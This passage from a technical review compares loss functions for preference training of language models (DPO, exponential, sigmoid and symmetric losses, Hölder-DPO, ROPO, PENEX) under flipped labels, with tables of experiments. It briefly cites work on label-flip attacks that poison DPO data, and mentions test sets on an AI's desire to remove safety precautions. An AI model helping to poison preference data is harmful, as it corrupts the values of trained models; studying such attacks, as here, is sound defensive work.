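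Polynomial tails have a drawback when the labels are right. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, proved that they can lead to a direction with a poor margin. With a tail of 1/m, the smallest margin can be as low as the order of 1/√n for n examples. This helps in the example above, where the pair with the poor margin is the flipped one. But a correct label on an unusual prompt could also end up with a poor margin, because the loss doesn't distinguish it from an error. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues worked with known groups and mostly correct labels, so their gains don't show how polynomial tails would perform on noisy preference data.

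### How far real training gets

These limits apply to training that goes on forever, and actual runs may stop well before the tails matter. In DPO, whether a run reaches the tails depends on beta. When beta is 0.1, a margin of −4 requires a log-ratio difference of −40.

Sasaki and Sato recorded log-probabilities during one long run, in which they trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average gap between the preferred and the rejected response grew as follows:

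| Epoch | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap widened by 117 between the first and last epochs. At a beta of 0.1, this would add 11.7 to the average margin and put most pairs far into the right tail, where the logistic pull is about 0.00001. At a beta of 0.01, it would add only 1.2, and the pull would still be about 0.24. If beta were low enough, then, even 1,000 epochs on a tiny dataset would leave the average pair near the centre of the curve. The growth also slowed, as the theory predicts, and more than a third of it came in the first 100 epochs.

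Beta also affects the speed of training. Under plain gradient descent, it scales both the size of each update and the margin that a given update produces, so cutting beta to a tenth makes margins grow about a hundred times more slowly at first. Adam removes most of the effect on update size, so margins grow only about ten times more slowly.

A low beta slows the rise in the flipped labels' share of the pull, but it also makes fitted labels keep pulling on the model for longer. At a beta of 0.01, the logistic pull drops below 0.02 only after the log-ratio difference reaches about 400. Given enough training, each label, including each flipped one, can move the model ten times further from its reference than at a beta of 0.1.

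Early stopping limits memorization in a similar way. In the quality and quirk example, under either the exponential or the logistic loss, if training stops when the correct pairs reach a margin of 3, the model has learned to favor quality but hasn't yet fitted the flipped label. A flipped pair with a more distinctive quirk would be fitted sooner, so no single stopping point is always safe. Azar and colleagues also mention early stopping as a way to curb DPO's drift.

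Developers who use held-out data to decide when to stop training will get different answers depending on whether they measure error or loss. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The classifier made fewer mistakes but was more confident in them. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop.

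That advice suits a classifier with clean labels better than a reward model. If 5% of held-out preference labels are flipped and the model gives each of them a margin of −10, those labels alone add 0.5 to the average logistic loss. For comparison, a model that gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.69. Using held-out loss to decide when to stop would therefore end such a run early, even if the model ranked every pair correctly. Stopping early may still be useful for a reward model, because the size of its scores matters as well as their order.

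## Do exponential losses fare worse than logistic ones in neural networks?

Exponential losses have not clearly done worse than logistic ones in neural networks, but the evidence is limited. The main comparisons on preference pairs added no wrong labels. In experiments that did flip labels, on photographs, a modified exponential loss did better than the logistic loss. This partly contradicts the experience with AdaBoost, whose exponential loss concentrated on mislabelled examples.

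### Six losses on one summarization task

Tang and colleagues trained small language models to write summaries, using the logistic, exponential, Savage, hinge and squared losses, as well as a version of the squared loss that is flat beyond a margin of 1. These cover every kind of left tail, from the exponential loss, whose gradient grows without limit, to the Savage loss, whose gradient shrinks toward zero.

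In Tang and colleagues' first experiment, a model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the training pairs and later judged the trained models' summaries against those of a strong fixed opponent. For each loss, the team tried a range of betas and two learning rates, trained for 20,000 steps and tested the model every 2,000. Win rates rose at first, then fell as the model moved further from its starting point. Every loss reached about the same peak win rate at about the same distance from the start. The exponential loss's peak was slightly higher, but the team thought the difference might not be statistically significant.

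The best beta was around 1 for the two squared losses and around 10 for most of the others. At a beta of 10, a log-ratio difference of −0.4 gives a margin of −4, so the similar peaks probably don't arise just because margins stay near zero, where all the losses look alike.

These results provide little evidence about label noise, because the model that supplied the labels also judged the summaries, and few labels can have been wrong by its standard. A second experiment used the original human labels and a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, on 2,000 texts. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of beta mattered more. The human labels must include some mistakes, but Tang and colleagues neither estimated how many nor added more, so the exponential loss could still do worse when errors are common.

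### A loss that a language model proposed

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write new loss functions as code. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on each one, scored it on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4, and gave GPT-4 the score before asking for the next proposal. From about 100 candidates they singled out one that also did well on other tasks, and named it DiscoPOP:

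$$\ell(m) = \bigl(1-\sigma(m/\tau)\bigr)\log(1+e^{-m}) + \sigma(m/\tau)\,e^{-m}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

Because τ is so small, σ(m/τ) is almost a switch. At a margin of −0.2 the logistic term has 98% of the weight, and at +0.2 the exponential term does. DiscoPOP is therefore logistic where the model disagrees with the label and exponential where it agrees. Its right tail is nearly the same as DPO's because the exponential and logistic losses almost coincide at large positive margins. Its left tail is the same as DPO's, so its success is not evidence for an exponential left tail.

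The loss curve is unusual near a margin of zero. The logistic loss there is 0.69 and the exponential loss is 1, so switching from the first to the second makes the curve rise, with a dip at about −0.12 and a hump at about +0.07. Training starts on the slope between them, where the first updates lower the margin when they should raise it. With the beta of 0.05 that Lu and colleagues used in their search, the dip and the hump are only about 4 apart in log-ratio difference, and training evidently gets past the hump. At a beta of 0.01, they are about 19 apart. When Lu and colleagues used that beta to train a model to write positive film reviews, it kept writing mostly negative ones, and they suspected that it was caught in the dip.

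Two other losses from the same search allow a more direct comparison of left tails. CELL is the average of the logistic and exponential losses, so its left tail is exponential. PADLL is the logistic loss with its value halved at negative margins, so its gradient there is half as large.

| Loss | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
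| DPO | 7.89 | 78.7% | 11.2% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.92 | 79.3% | 13.2% |
| CELL | 7.93 | 71.8% | 10.3% |
| PADLL | 7.94 | 81.1% | 14.1% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that was not used in the search. CELL's win rate against the starting model was 7 points below DPO's, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Another DPO model, which Hugging Face trained with a very similar recipe, scored 75.8%, so repeated runs may well differ by 3 points. PADLL's lead over DPO is within that range, but CELL's deficit is larger.

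This is the best evidence in preference training that an exponential left tail is harmful, but the cause could also be beta. Lu and colleagues used the settings that suited DPO for every candidate loss. Near a margin of zero, CELL behaves like a squared loss with its minimum at a margin of 1.2, while DPO behaves like one with its minimum at 2, so at the same beta CELL holds the model closer to its reference. Tang and colleagues found that such differences mostly disappear when beta is chosen separately for each loss. With beta at 0.05, a pair also reaches a margin of −2 only at a log-ratio difference of −40, so few pairs may have moved far into the left tail.

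### Flipped labels on photographs

The best evidence on label noise comes from image classification. Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach (2025), in *PENEX*, adapted AdaBoost's loss for neural networks that give each possible class a score. For an image with label y and class scores f, their loss is

$$e^{-\alpha f_y} + \rho \sum_j e^{f_j}$$

The first term is the exponential loss on the labelled class. On its own, it would keep falling if the network raised all its scores together, so the second term penalises high scores. The algorithm estimates ρ during training, which leaves only α to tune.

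They trained a small network for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They compared PENEX with cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes, and with label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each label.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | PENEX |
|---|---|---|---|
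| Original | 78.5% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| 10% flipped at random | 72.4% | 74.7% | 76.6% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 40% flipped at random | 56.9% | 59.0% | 60.5% |
| Real errors by human annotators | 69.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| 10% flipped in five classes, to a similar class | 75.9% | 76.7% | 76.5% |

PENEX beat cross-entropy in every row, and its lead was larger with random flips than without them, although AdaBoost's record would suggest the opposite. Its lead over label smoothing was smaller, and vanished for human errors and for flips between similar classes. Both are probably closer than random flips to the mistakes annotators make on preference pairs. The standard deviations of about 0.4 points come from resampling the test images, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the networks were retrained.

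The parameter α controls how exponential the loss is. If the labelled class's score drops by 4, the gradient of the first term grows by a factor of 54.6 when α is 1, but only by 4% when α is 0.01. As α approaches zero, PENEX turns into cross-entropy, because the first term becomes the straight line 1 − αf_y, and if the network sets the overall level of its scores to minimise the loss, what remains is cross-entropy times a constant. Kladny and colleagues tuned α between 0 and 1 for the CIFAR-10 experiments, so the winning loss may have had a much gentler left tail than AdaBoost's. They found that larger values often gave better accuracy late in training, though a value of 3.2 made training less stable.

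Gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer, both standard in neural network training, also limit the effect of a steep left tail. Kladny and colleagues used both. Clipping caps the size of any single update, and Adam evens out the size of the steps. A flipped label with a very large gradient can still dominate its own batch of 64 images, but it can't easily outweigh the other batches. AdaBoost has no such cap, and each of its rounds uses the whole dataset.

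Cross-entropy may also have done badly because training was long. Two hundred epochs at a fixed learning rate give a network plenty of time to memorise flipped labels, and Kladny and colleagues deliberately left the learning rate untuned so that no method could delay overfitting. Preference training often lasts only one to three epochs, so an advantage that develops late in training might not appear.

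The results for focal loss, another method in the comparison, fit the earlier calculations about the right tail. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies confidently, so its pull fades faster than that of cross-entropy as the margin grows, leaving a larger share of the pull to flipped labels. With 10% of labels flipped at random, focal loss reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for cross-entropy. It was also less accurate than cross-entropy in every other row of the table.

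On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, PENEX scored 59.0% and cross-entropy 64.8%. Kladny and colleagues see this as a sign that PENEX helps only when data are scarce. The left tail is very unlikely to explain the gap, because they set α to 0.01 without tuning it, and at that value the first term is almost a straight line. The learning rate seems a likelier reason, since unstable training forced them to set it 100 times lower than for the other methods.

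### From ten classes to two responses

Kladny and colleagues also tried the exponential loss without their penalty on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, but it failed because all the scores grew without limit. This failure doesn't apply to preference pairs, where the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

An older way to stop the scores from growing together is to force them to sum to zero. Kladny and colleagues built this constraint into a network, and its outputs stopped being valid numbers after about 80 epochs. With only two classes, the constraint makes one score the negative of the other, so the margin m is twice the labelled class's score and the loss is e^(−m/2). Because this is the pairwise exponential loss with the margin halved, the failure is more relevant to reward models and DPO than PENEX's successes are.

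It is still weak evidence about them. The breakdown came late in a long run with ten classes, and Kladny and colleagues did not trace its cause. If the cause was overflow, reproducing it would take extreme margins. In single-precision arithmetic, e^(−m) becomes too large to represent at a margin of about −89. At a beta of 0.1, DPO would reach that margin only with a log-ratio difference of about −890, which a short run is unlikely to produce.

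The exponential term alone doesn't explain PENEX's good results either. When Kladny and colleagues replaced PENEX's penalty with two alternatives, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 79.3% to 76.5% and 75.7%, both below cross-entropy. A reward model trained with the pairwise exponential loss would have no such penalty unless its developers added one on each response's score, and Kladny and colleagues did not test that. Their experiments show that a neural network can tolerate flipped labels when trained with a loss that has an exponential term, but not whether the exponential loss on preference pairs would do better or worse than DPO.

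### How accuracy falls as more labels flip

The most systematic measurements in preference training leave out the exponential loss. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with the logistic loss (DPO), the squared loss (IPO) and the hinge loss (SLiC). They flipped 0% to 50% of the labels in 5-point steps, trained for two epochs at a beta of 0.1 and averaged ten runs.

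The data were statements about how an AI might behave, which Anthropic had published for testing language models. One set dealt with a desire to remove safety precautions and another with a willingness to make acausal trades, meaning deals between parties who cannot communicate. Im and Li measured how well separated the positive and negative statements in each set were by computing the distance between the averages of the model's internal representations of them. The distance was 5.1 for safety precautions and 18.3 for acausal trades.

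Under all three losses, accuracy on the better separated set held up until a larger share of the labels was wrong, then fell towards 50%. On the other set, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated both sets best and was the most robust to flipped labels, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both.

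Im and Li saw the same pattern with a linear model and artificial data, which let them vary one property at a time over 100 runs. Accuracy fell more slowly when there were more examples and when each group of examples clustered more tightly around its average. According to their theory, when clusters are loose, the number of examples needed to withstand a flip rate ε grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, that means about 1.6 times as many examples at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

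In experiments by Luo and colleagues, error also rose faster at higher flip rates. Even with their reliability-weighted version of DPO, which gives suspicious labels less weight, the relative error of the estimates was 0.285 with 20% of labels flipped, 0.398 with 30% and 0.612 with 40%.

### Why the first steps hardly depend on the loss

Im and Li's theory explains why three losses with different tails can behave similarly. Every pair has equal weight when DPO starts, so the first update moves the model along the average of the pairs' feature differences, each pointing towards the response labelled better. A different loss changes the length of this step but not its direction.

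As with the unhinged loss, random label flips at a rate ε shrink this average to about 1 − 2ε of its length without changing its direction much. The model still learns the right order as long as the shortened average is large compared with the random variation in the sample, so separation and the number of examples matter a lot.

The pulls begin to differ once the margins move, and the boundary between the two answers then starts to turn. Im and Li bounded how fast this can happen. For the angle to stay below arcsin δ, the training time t must satisfy

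$$t \le \frac{\delta\,\tau}{4\beta^2 D}$$

Here τ is the inverse of the learning rate and D is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss changes at positive margins. The shape of the loss affects the guarantee only through D, which is 1/4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the squared loss. D would be 1 for the exponential loss, so the guarantee would last at most a quarter as long as for the logistic loss.

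During that time the margins are tiny, so the left tail can't matter much. With δ at 0.1, which allows the boundary to turn by about 6 degrees, every margin stays within about 0.1 of zero under the logistic loss. If 95 correct pairs had margins of +0.1 and five flipped pairs had margins of −0.1, the flipped pairs would supply 6.0% of the pull under the exponential loss and 5.5% under the logistic.

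However, the theory assumes that the features are fixed vectors of length 1, that the two possible answers are single tokens, and that training stops early. In Llama-3.1-8B, the representations that Im and Li measured had an average length of about 140, so real margins may quickly leave the range the theory covers. The experiments with full fine-tuning still followed the predicted pattern, but they ran for only two epochs on fairly simple data.

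### When margins grow

If training goes on long enough for margins to spread, a flipped label has very different effects under the exponential and logistic losses. Flipping a label removes its pull in the right direction and adds a pull in the wrong one, so the update changes by the sum of the pulls at margins m and −m. For the logistic loss this sum is always 1. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of identity to calculate, before any training, how much damage an attacker could do by flipping each pair. The result depends only on the features of the two responses. For the exponential loss the sum is e^m + e^(−m), so a flip does more damage as the model's margin in favor of the right answer grows. The sum is 2 at a margin of zero, 7.5 at ±2 and 54.6 at ±4.

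How often this happens depends on which labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who make most of their mistakes when two responses have similar scores, which they considered more realistic than random flips. Such errors can make up a large share of the data without putting many pairs in the far left tail. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated Bradley-Terry choices differed from the noiseless labels in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. The scaling trend from the clean data persisted with a slightly looser fit, although the theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy.

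*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared the Bradley-Terry model with the Thurstonian model, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of the sigmoid. The Thurstonian loss has a steeper left tail than the logistic loss, with a pull of about 4.2 at a margin of −4, but a far gentler one than the exponential loss. The experiment made 10% to 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by giving each option a 40% to 60% chance of winning. Regret, the reward lost by relying on the learned model, rose with the share of ambiguous comparisons under both losses. But a Bradley-Terry model that has learned these probabilities gives ambiguous pairs margins between −0.41 and 0.41, so this kind of noise hardly tests the left tail.

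## Do losses that discount implausible labels protect a preference model?

Losses that discount implausible labels protect preference models against random flips, though in several tests on language models they gained only a few percentage points. They are less dependable when the errors follow a pattern, because a model that has learned the pattern no longer assigns the wrong labels low probability. SymPO, Hölder-DPO and ROPO apply such losses to preference training, and all three use the sigmoid loss or a closely related one.

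### How random flips cancel out

Suppose every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. A pair with margin m under its correct label then has a loss of ℓ(m) with probability 1 − ε and ℓ(−m) with probability ε. For a symmetric loss, ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m) always add up to a constant K, so ℓ(−m) equals K − ℓ(m), and the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(K - \ell(m)\bigr) = \varepsilon K + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$$

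The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the second is the clean loss multiplied by a number that is positive when ε is below one half. The same holds for the average over all pairs, so the parameters that minimise the clean loss also minimise the noisy one. This doesn't require knowing ε, and it works for both linear and flexible models.

The sigmoid loss is symmetric with K = 1, meaning that its values at any margin and at the negative of that margin add up to 1. The same is true of the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of +1 and is flat outside that range. The logistic loss is not symmetric, because the same sum rises from 1.39 at a margin of zero to 4.04 at ±4, so random label flips act as a penalty on large margins.

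Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out how this penalty affects DPO. If careful annotators would choose a response 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, the best DPO model gives that response a 74% chance of being chosen. Liang and colleagues conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, but the model still ranks the right response first. The ranking goes wrong only when the model can't fit each pair separately, as in Long and Servedio's construction.

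For the same pair, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the model predicts 100%, with or without the flips. This would be true even if careful annotators chose the response only 60% of the time. A model trained with this loss therefore learns which response the majority prefers but not how large the majority is. Nishimori and colleagues, who developed SymPO, acknowledge that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size. This is a drawback for a reward model because reinforcement learning uses the size of its scores.

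The proof also assumes that the flip rate is the same for all pairs. If the rate varies, each pair's clean loss is multiplied by its own factor of 1 − 2ε. Pairs with a high flip rate then count for less, and pairs with a rate above one half push the model toward the wrong preference. In the earlier example with 90 right labels and 10 wrong ones, the rate was 100% on the ten pairs that mattered most, so symmetry gave no protection.

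### Errors that favour one side

In ordinary classification, a symmetric loss is not enough to handle label noise when one label is flipped more often than the other. In *RoLNiP*, Maheshwara and Manwani (2023) studied pairs that annotators mark as "same class" or "different class". They proved that a symmetric loss tolerates the noise when both labels are flipped at the same rate, but when the rates differed, they had to know or estimate both.

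Preference pairs can avoid this problem because swapping the two responses leaves the margin unchanged, so shuffling the order within each pair doesn't affect the loss. In an example from Nishimori and colleagues, the first response is truly better in 80% of pairs, and half of the labels that should favour the second response are flipped, so 10% of all labels are wrong. After shuffling, the flip rate is 10% in both directions.

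A symmetric loss works for an annotator who tends to click on the left-hand response, provided that the interface places responses at random. It doesn't work for Nishimori and colleagues' motivating example, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Shuffling the positions can't remove that bias, because the annotator favours GPT-4's response wherever it appears. Suppose careful annotators would choose GPT-4's response 40% of the time on some type of pair, and 30% of the labels that should go to GPT-3 are flipped. GPT-4's response then gets 58% of the labels (40% plus 0.3 × 60%), and the model learns to prefer that response under a symmetric loss, as it would under the logistic loss.

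### What the ranking guarantee covers

Nishimori and colleagues proved that minimising a symmetric loss on noisy labels gives a rank-preserving reward, which orders every pair of responses the same way as the true reward. They also proved that a language model optimised for such a reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model, has a higher average true reward than the reference model.

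The guarantee requires that the majority of careful choices always agree with the true reward, that every possible pair can appear in the data, and that training finds the best possible reward function with unlimited data. It doesn't quantify the improvement. It also doesn't cover a reward model that gets 95% of pairs right, because rank preservation allows no exceptions.

Under these conditions the logistic loss would work equally well, because the ranking theorem also covers it and, as van Rooyen and colleagues pointed out, random flips don't change the majority label. Symmetric losses have an advantage only when the model is restricted or the data are limited, which may be the normal situation but isn't one the theorem covers.

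### From digits to dialogue

In their first experiment, Nishimori and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits. Each image's reward was its digit, and simulated annotators chose between the images according to the Bradley-Terry model, so even the "clean" labels contained some wrong choices between neighbouring digits. The researchers then flipped more labels, trained the model for 100 epochs and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher score.

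| Additional labels flipped | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged | Logistic | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 20% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| 30% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% | 58.3% | 57.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses did far better than the logistic loss once labels were flipped, probably because a network has time to memorise wrong labels over 100 epochs but does so much more slowly when the loss's gradient shrinks in the left tail. The unhinged loss is also symmetric, but its accuracy was poor from the start. All three symmetric losses still got worse as the flip rate rose. The proof assumes unlimited data, whereas here the sample stays the same size while flipping 40% of labels reduces the useful signal to a fifth of its original strength.

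The gains were smaller with language models. Nishimori and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Anthropic's HH (helpful and harmless) dialogues and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's responses with reference responses.

| Win rate | HH, 0% flipped | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, 0% flipped | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
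|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's loss | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss led DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, but more than half of each lead was already there with no labels flipped. Errors already in the datasets could explain that. So could the use of the same beta and learning rate for every loss, since the sigmoid loss starts with half the gradient of DPO's logistic loss. The researchers averaged over ten random seeds, but these varied only the generated responses, so the significance tests don't account for variation between training runs.

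### The extra factor in Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues arrived at a similar loss from robust statistics. DPO can be seen as matching the model's probabilities to the data by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is very sensitive to observations that the model considers nearly impossible. They replaced it with the Hölder divergence, which multiplies each observation's influence by a power of its predicted probability. The pull in the influence function changes from 1 − p to

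$$p^{\gamma}\,(1-p)$$

where p is again the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice, and γ is a positive number that the user sets. As the model contradicts a label ever more strongly, p goes to zero and so does the extra factor, which makes the method redescending. The proof assumes that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities stay bounded.

When γ is 1, the pull is p(1 − p), the same as for the sigmoid loss. When γ is between 0 and 1, the pull matches that of Sypherd and colleagues' alpha-loss, with γ = 1 − 1/α.

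The loss that Fujisawa and colleagues actually train with is slightly different. The divergence contains an integral that depends only on the model, and because they can't compute it, they estimate it from the training pairs. That gives each pair the loss

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

and a pull of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². For γ = 1 the loss is (1 − p)² − 1, the Savage loss shifted down by one. For γ = 2, their default, the pull is 6p²(1 − p)², which is the same at m and −m. The loss is therefore symmetric (its values at m and −m always add up to −1), so the proof for random flips covers Hölder-DPO as they ran it. It discounts more sharply than the sigmoid loss. At a margin of −4, its pull is 0.5% of its peak, compared with 7% for the sigmoid.

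### Was it the first redescending method?

Fujisawa and colleagues describe Hölder-DPO as the first alignment method with a provable redescending property. They seem to have been the first to define that property for preference training and prove that a method has it, but others had already used redescending losses in such training. Tang and colleagues trained language models with the Savage loss in 2024. SymPO, from the same year as Hölder-DPO, uses the sigmoid and ramp losses, and the ramp loss has zero gradient below a margin of −1.

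ROPO comes close but doesn't qualify. Its loss is a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses, with α times as much weight on the sigmoid, and its pull is

$$\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$$

Liang and colleagues used α = 14 in their main experiments. At that value, the pull peaks at 1 just below a margin of zero, then falls and levels off near 0.25 in the left tail.

Dr. DPO, an earlier variant built for noisy labels, is a harder case for the claim. Fujisawa and colleagues list it among the methods that are not redescending, and give its objective as −β′ log(average of p^(1/β′)), where β′ is a setting separate from beta. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) used β′ = 1, the value that Dr. DPO's developers recommend. The objective is then the negative logarithm of the average p. Since the average p is 1 minus the average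 sigmoid loss, the objective and the average sigmoid loss are lowest at the same parameters. For any positive β′, a pair's pull is proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), which fades to zero in the left tail. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending under the objective that Fujisawa and colleagues list, and that part of their theorem appears to be wrong.

| Method | Pull as the margin becomes very negative | Flipped share of pull at ±2 | At ±4 |
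|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | approaches 1 | 28% | 74% |
| ROPO's loss, α = 14 | approaches 0.25 | 7% | 20% |
| SymPO with the sigmoid loss | fades to zero | 5% | 5% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | fades to zero | 5% | 5% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | fades to zero | 5% | 5% |

The shares come from the earlier example of 95 correct pairs and five flipped ones. ROPO's remaining pull looks harmless at these margins, but at ±8 the flipped pairs would supply 91% of the total pull.

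### Estimating how many labels are flipped

Hölder-DPO has a second use that the other methods lack, which is to estimate the share of flipped labels without any clean data. If flipped labels no longer influence the fit, the model is in effect being matched to the clean part of the data, which makes up only 1 − ε of the whole. Fujisawa and colleagues add a scale factor to the model, solve for its best value, and take the shortfall from 1 as the estimate of ε. Their formula simplifies to

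$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\overline{p}\;\cdot\;\overline{p^{\gamma}}}{\overline{p^{1+\gamma}}}$$

where a bar means the average over all training pairs. If p is 1 for every correct label and 0 for every flipped one, the result is exactly the share of flipped labels. They then flag that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest p.

The formula depends on the assumption, which the paper calls tail contamination, that a well-trained model gives flipped labels almost no probability. In general, the formula measures how unequal the fitted probabilities are, whatever the cause. Suppose no label is wrong, but half of the pairs are near ties with p = 0.5 and the other half are clear cases with p = 0.95. With γ = 2, the formula still gives an estimate of 15% flipped labels.

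The first experiment suited the assumption. GPT-2 Large wrote continuations of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less, which took out the closest calls, and then flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO and the other variants at every flip rate. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to about 20% and then levelled off. With 40% flipped, the results depended on γ:

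| γ | Average reward | Estimated share flipped | Flagged labels that were flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

With the default γ of 2, nearly all the flagged labels were wrong, but they included only 55% of the flipped labels. If they were removed, 24% of the remaining labels would still be flipped. With a γ of 6, the flagged labels included 86% of the flipped ones, but choosing that value would require knowing the flip rate.

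Detection was almost perfect on Golden HH, a version of the Anthropic data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. That is probably an easy test, since flipping a label marks an older, weaker response as better than GPT-4's, and the model can learn to recognise GPT-4's style. On OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 40% of labels flipped had a win rate of 63.1% with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO and 58.0% with DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 64.7%, 62.0% and 60.2%.

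### Cleaning Anthropic's data

Fujisawa and colleagues also ran Hölder-DPO on the original HH data, without flipping any labels. It estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier reports of inconsistent labels in this dataset. Retraining without the flagged pairs improved every method's win rate, and DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The researchers expected this because simpler methods can learn more effectively once the noise is gone. If that is right, a redescending loss may be more useful for finding bad pairs than for the final training run.

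The improvement shows that the flagged pairs were poor training data, but not that they were mislabelled. Fujisawa and colleagues read examples and found many prompts that a model ought to refuse, where both responses gave the information anyway. Neither response is good, so the label may provide little information about what the model should do, whichever response it marks as better. It makes sense to drop such a pair, but not to count it as a flipped label. Fujisawa and colleagues also warn that the method treats the majority view as the truth and minority opinions as noise.

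### How ROPO filters pairs

In ROPO, Liang and colleagues alternate between training with their loss and dropping suspicious pairs, the 20% on which the loss is highest. The prompt of a dropped pair may still be useful, so they let the model write new responses to it. They pair each new response with one of the two original responses, assume that the original is better, and add the new pair with the lowest loss to the data.

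They argue that the sigmoid part of the loss makes flipped labels easier to spot. When 30% of labels are flipped and careful annotators agree only 60% of the time, their theorems guarantee that flipped labels have higher losses than correct ones only if a DPO model's probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their optimal values. With the sigmoid loss, the probabilities only need to be within 50 points.

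The comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The sigmoid loss has its optimum at 100% for the better response, so being within 50 points of it only means ranking the pair correctly. For any one model, the two losses also put the pairs in the same order, because both fall as the margin rises. The sigmoid loss can improve detection only by training a better model. It apparently did so in the experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, where, among the 20% of pairs with the highest losses, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO and about 34% under DPO.

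Even so, 40% of the pairs that ROPO would drop had correct labels. Dropping a fixed proportion of pairs can make this worse. If only 5% of labels are flipped, dropping 20% of the pairs removes at least three correctly labeled pairs for every mislabeled one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest adapting the proportion to the data.

They tested the parts of ROPO separately by training Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback:

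| Win rate | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and new pairs | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

In these results, the loss helps more than filtering, which Liang and colleagues call the most effective part. With 40% of labels flipped, the loss adds 3.7 points and filtering adds another 1.7. Without added flips, the loss alone scores 1.4 points below DPO. This might be because the loss also discounts correct labels, but other developers trained the DPO model, so differences in the training recipe could also explain the gap.

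On the Reddit summaries with no labels flipped, the full ROPO method led DPO by 16 points with Mistral-7B and 22 with Llama-2-7B. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to noise already in the data. The new pairs ROPO generates seem at least as likely a cause, since DPO doesn't train on them. When Nishimori and colleagues used only ROPO's loss, its lead on unflipped data was 1.8 points on HH and 2.6 on UltraFeedback.

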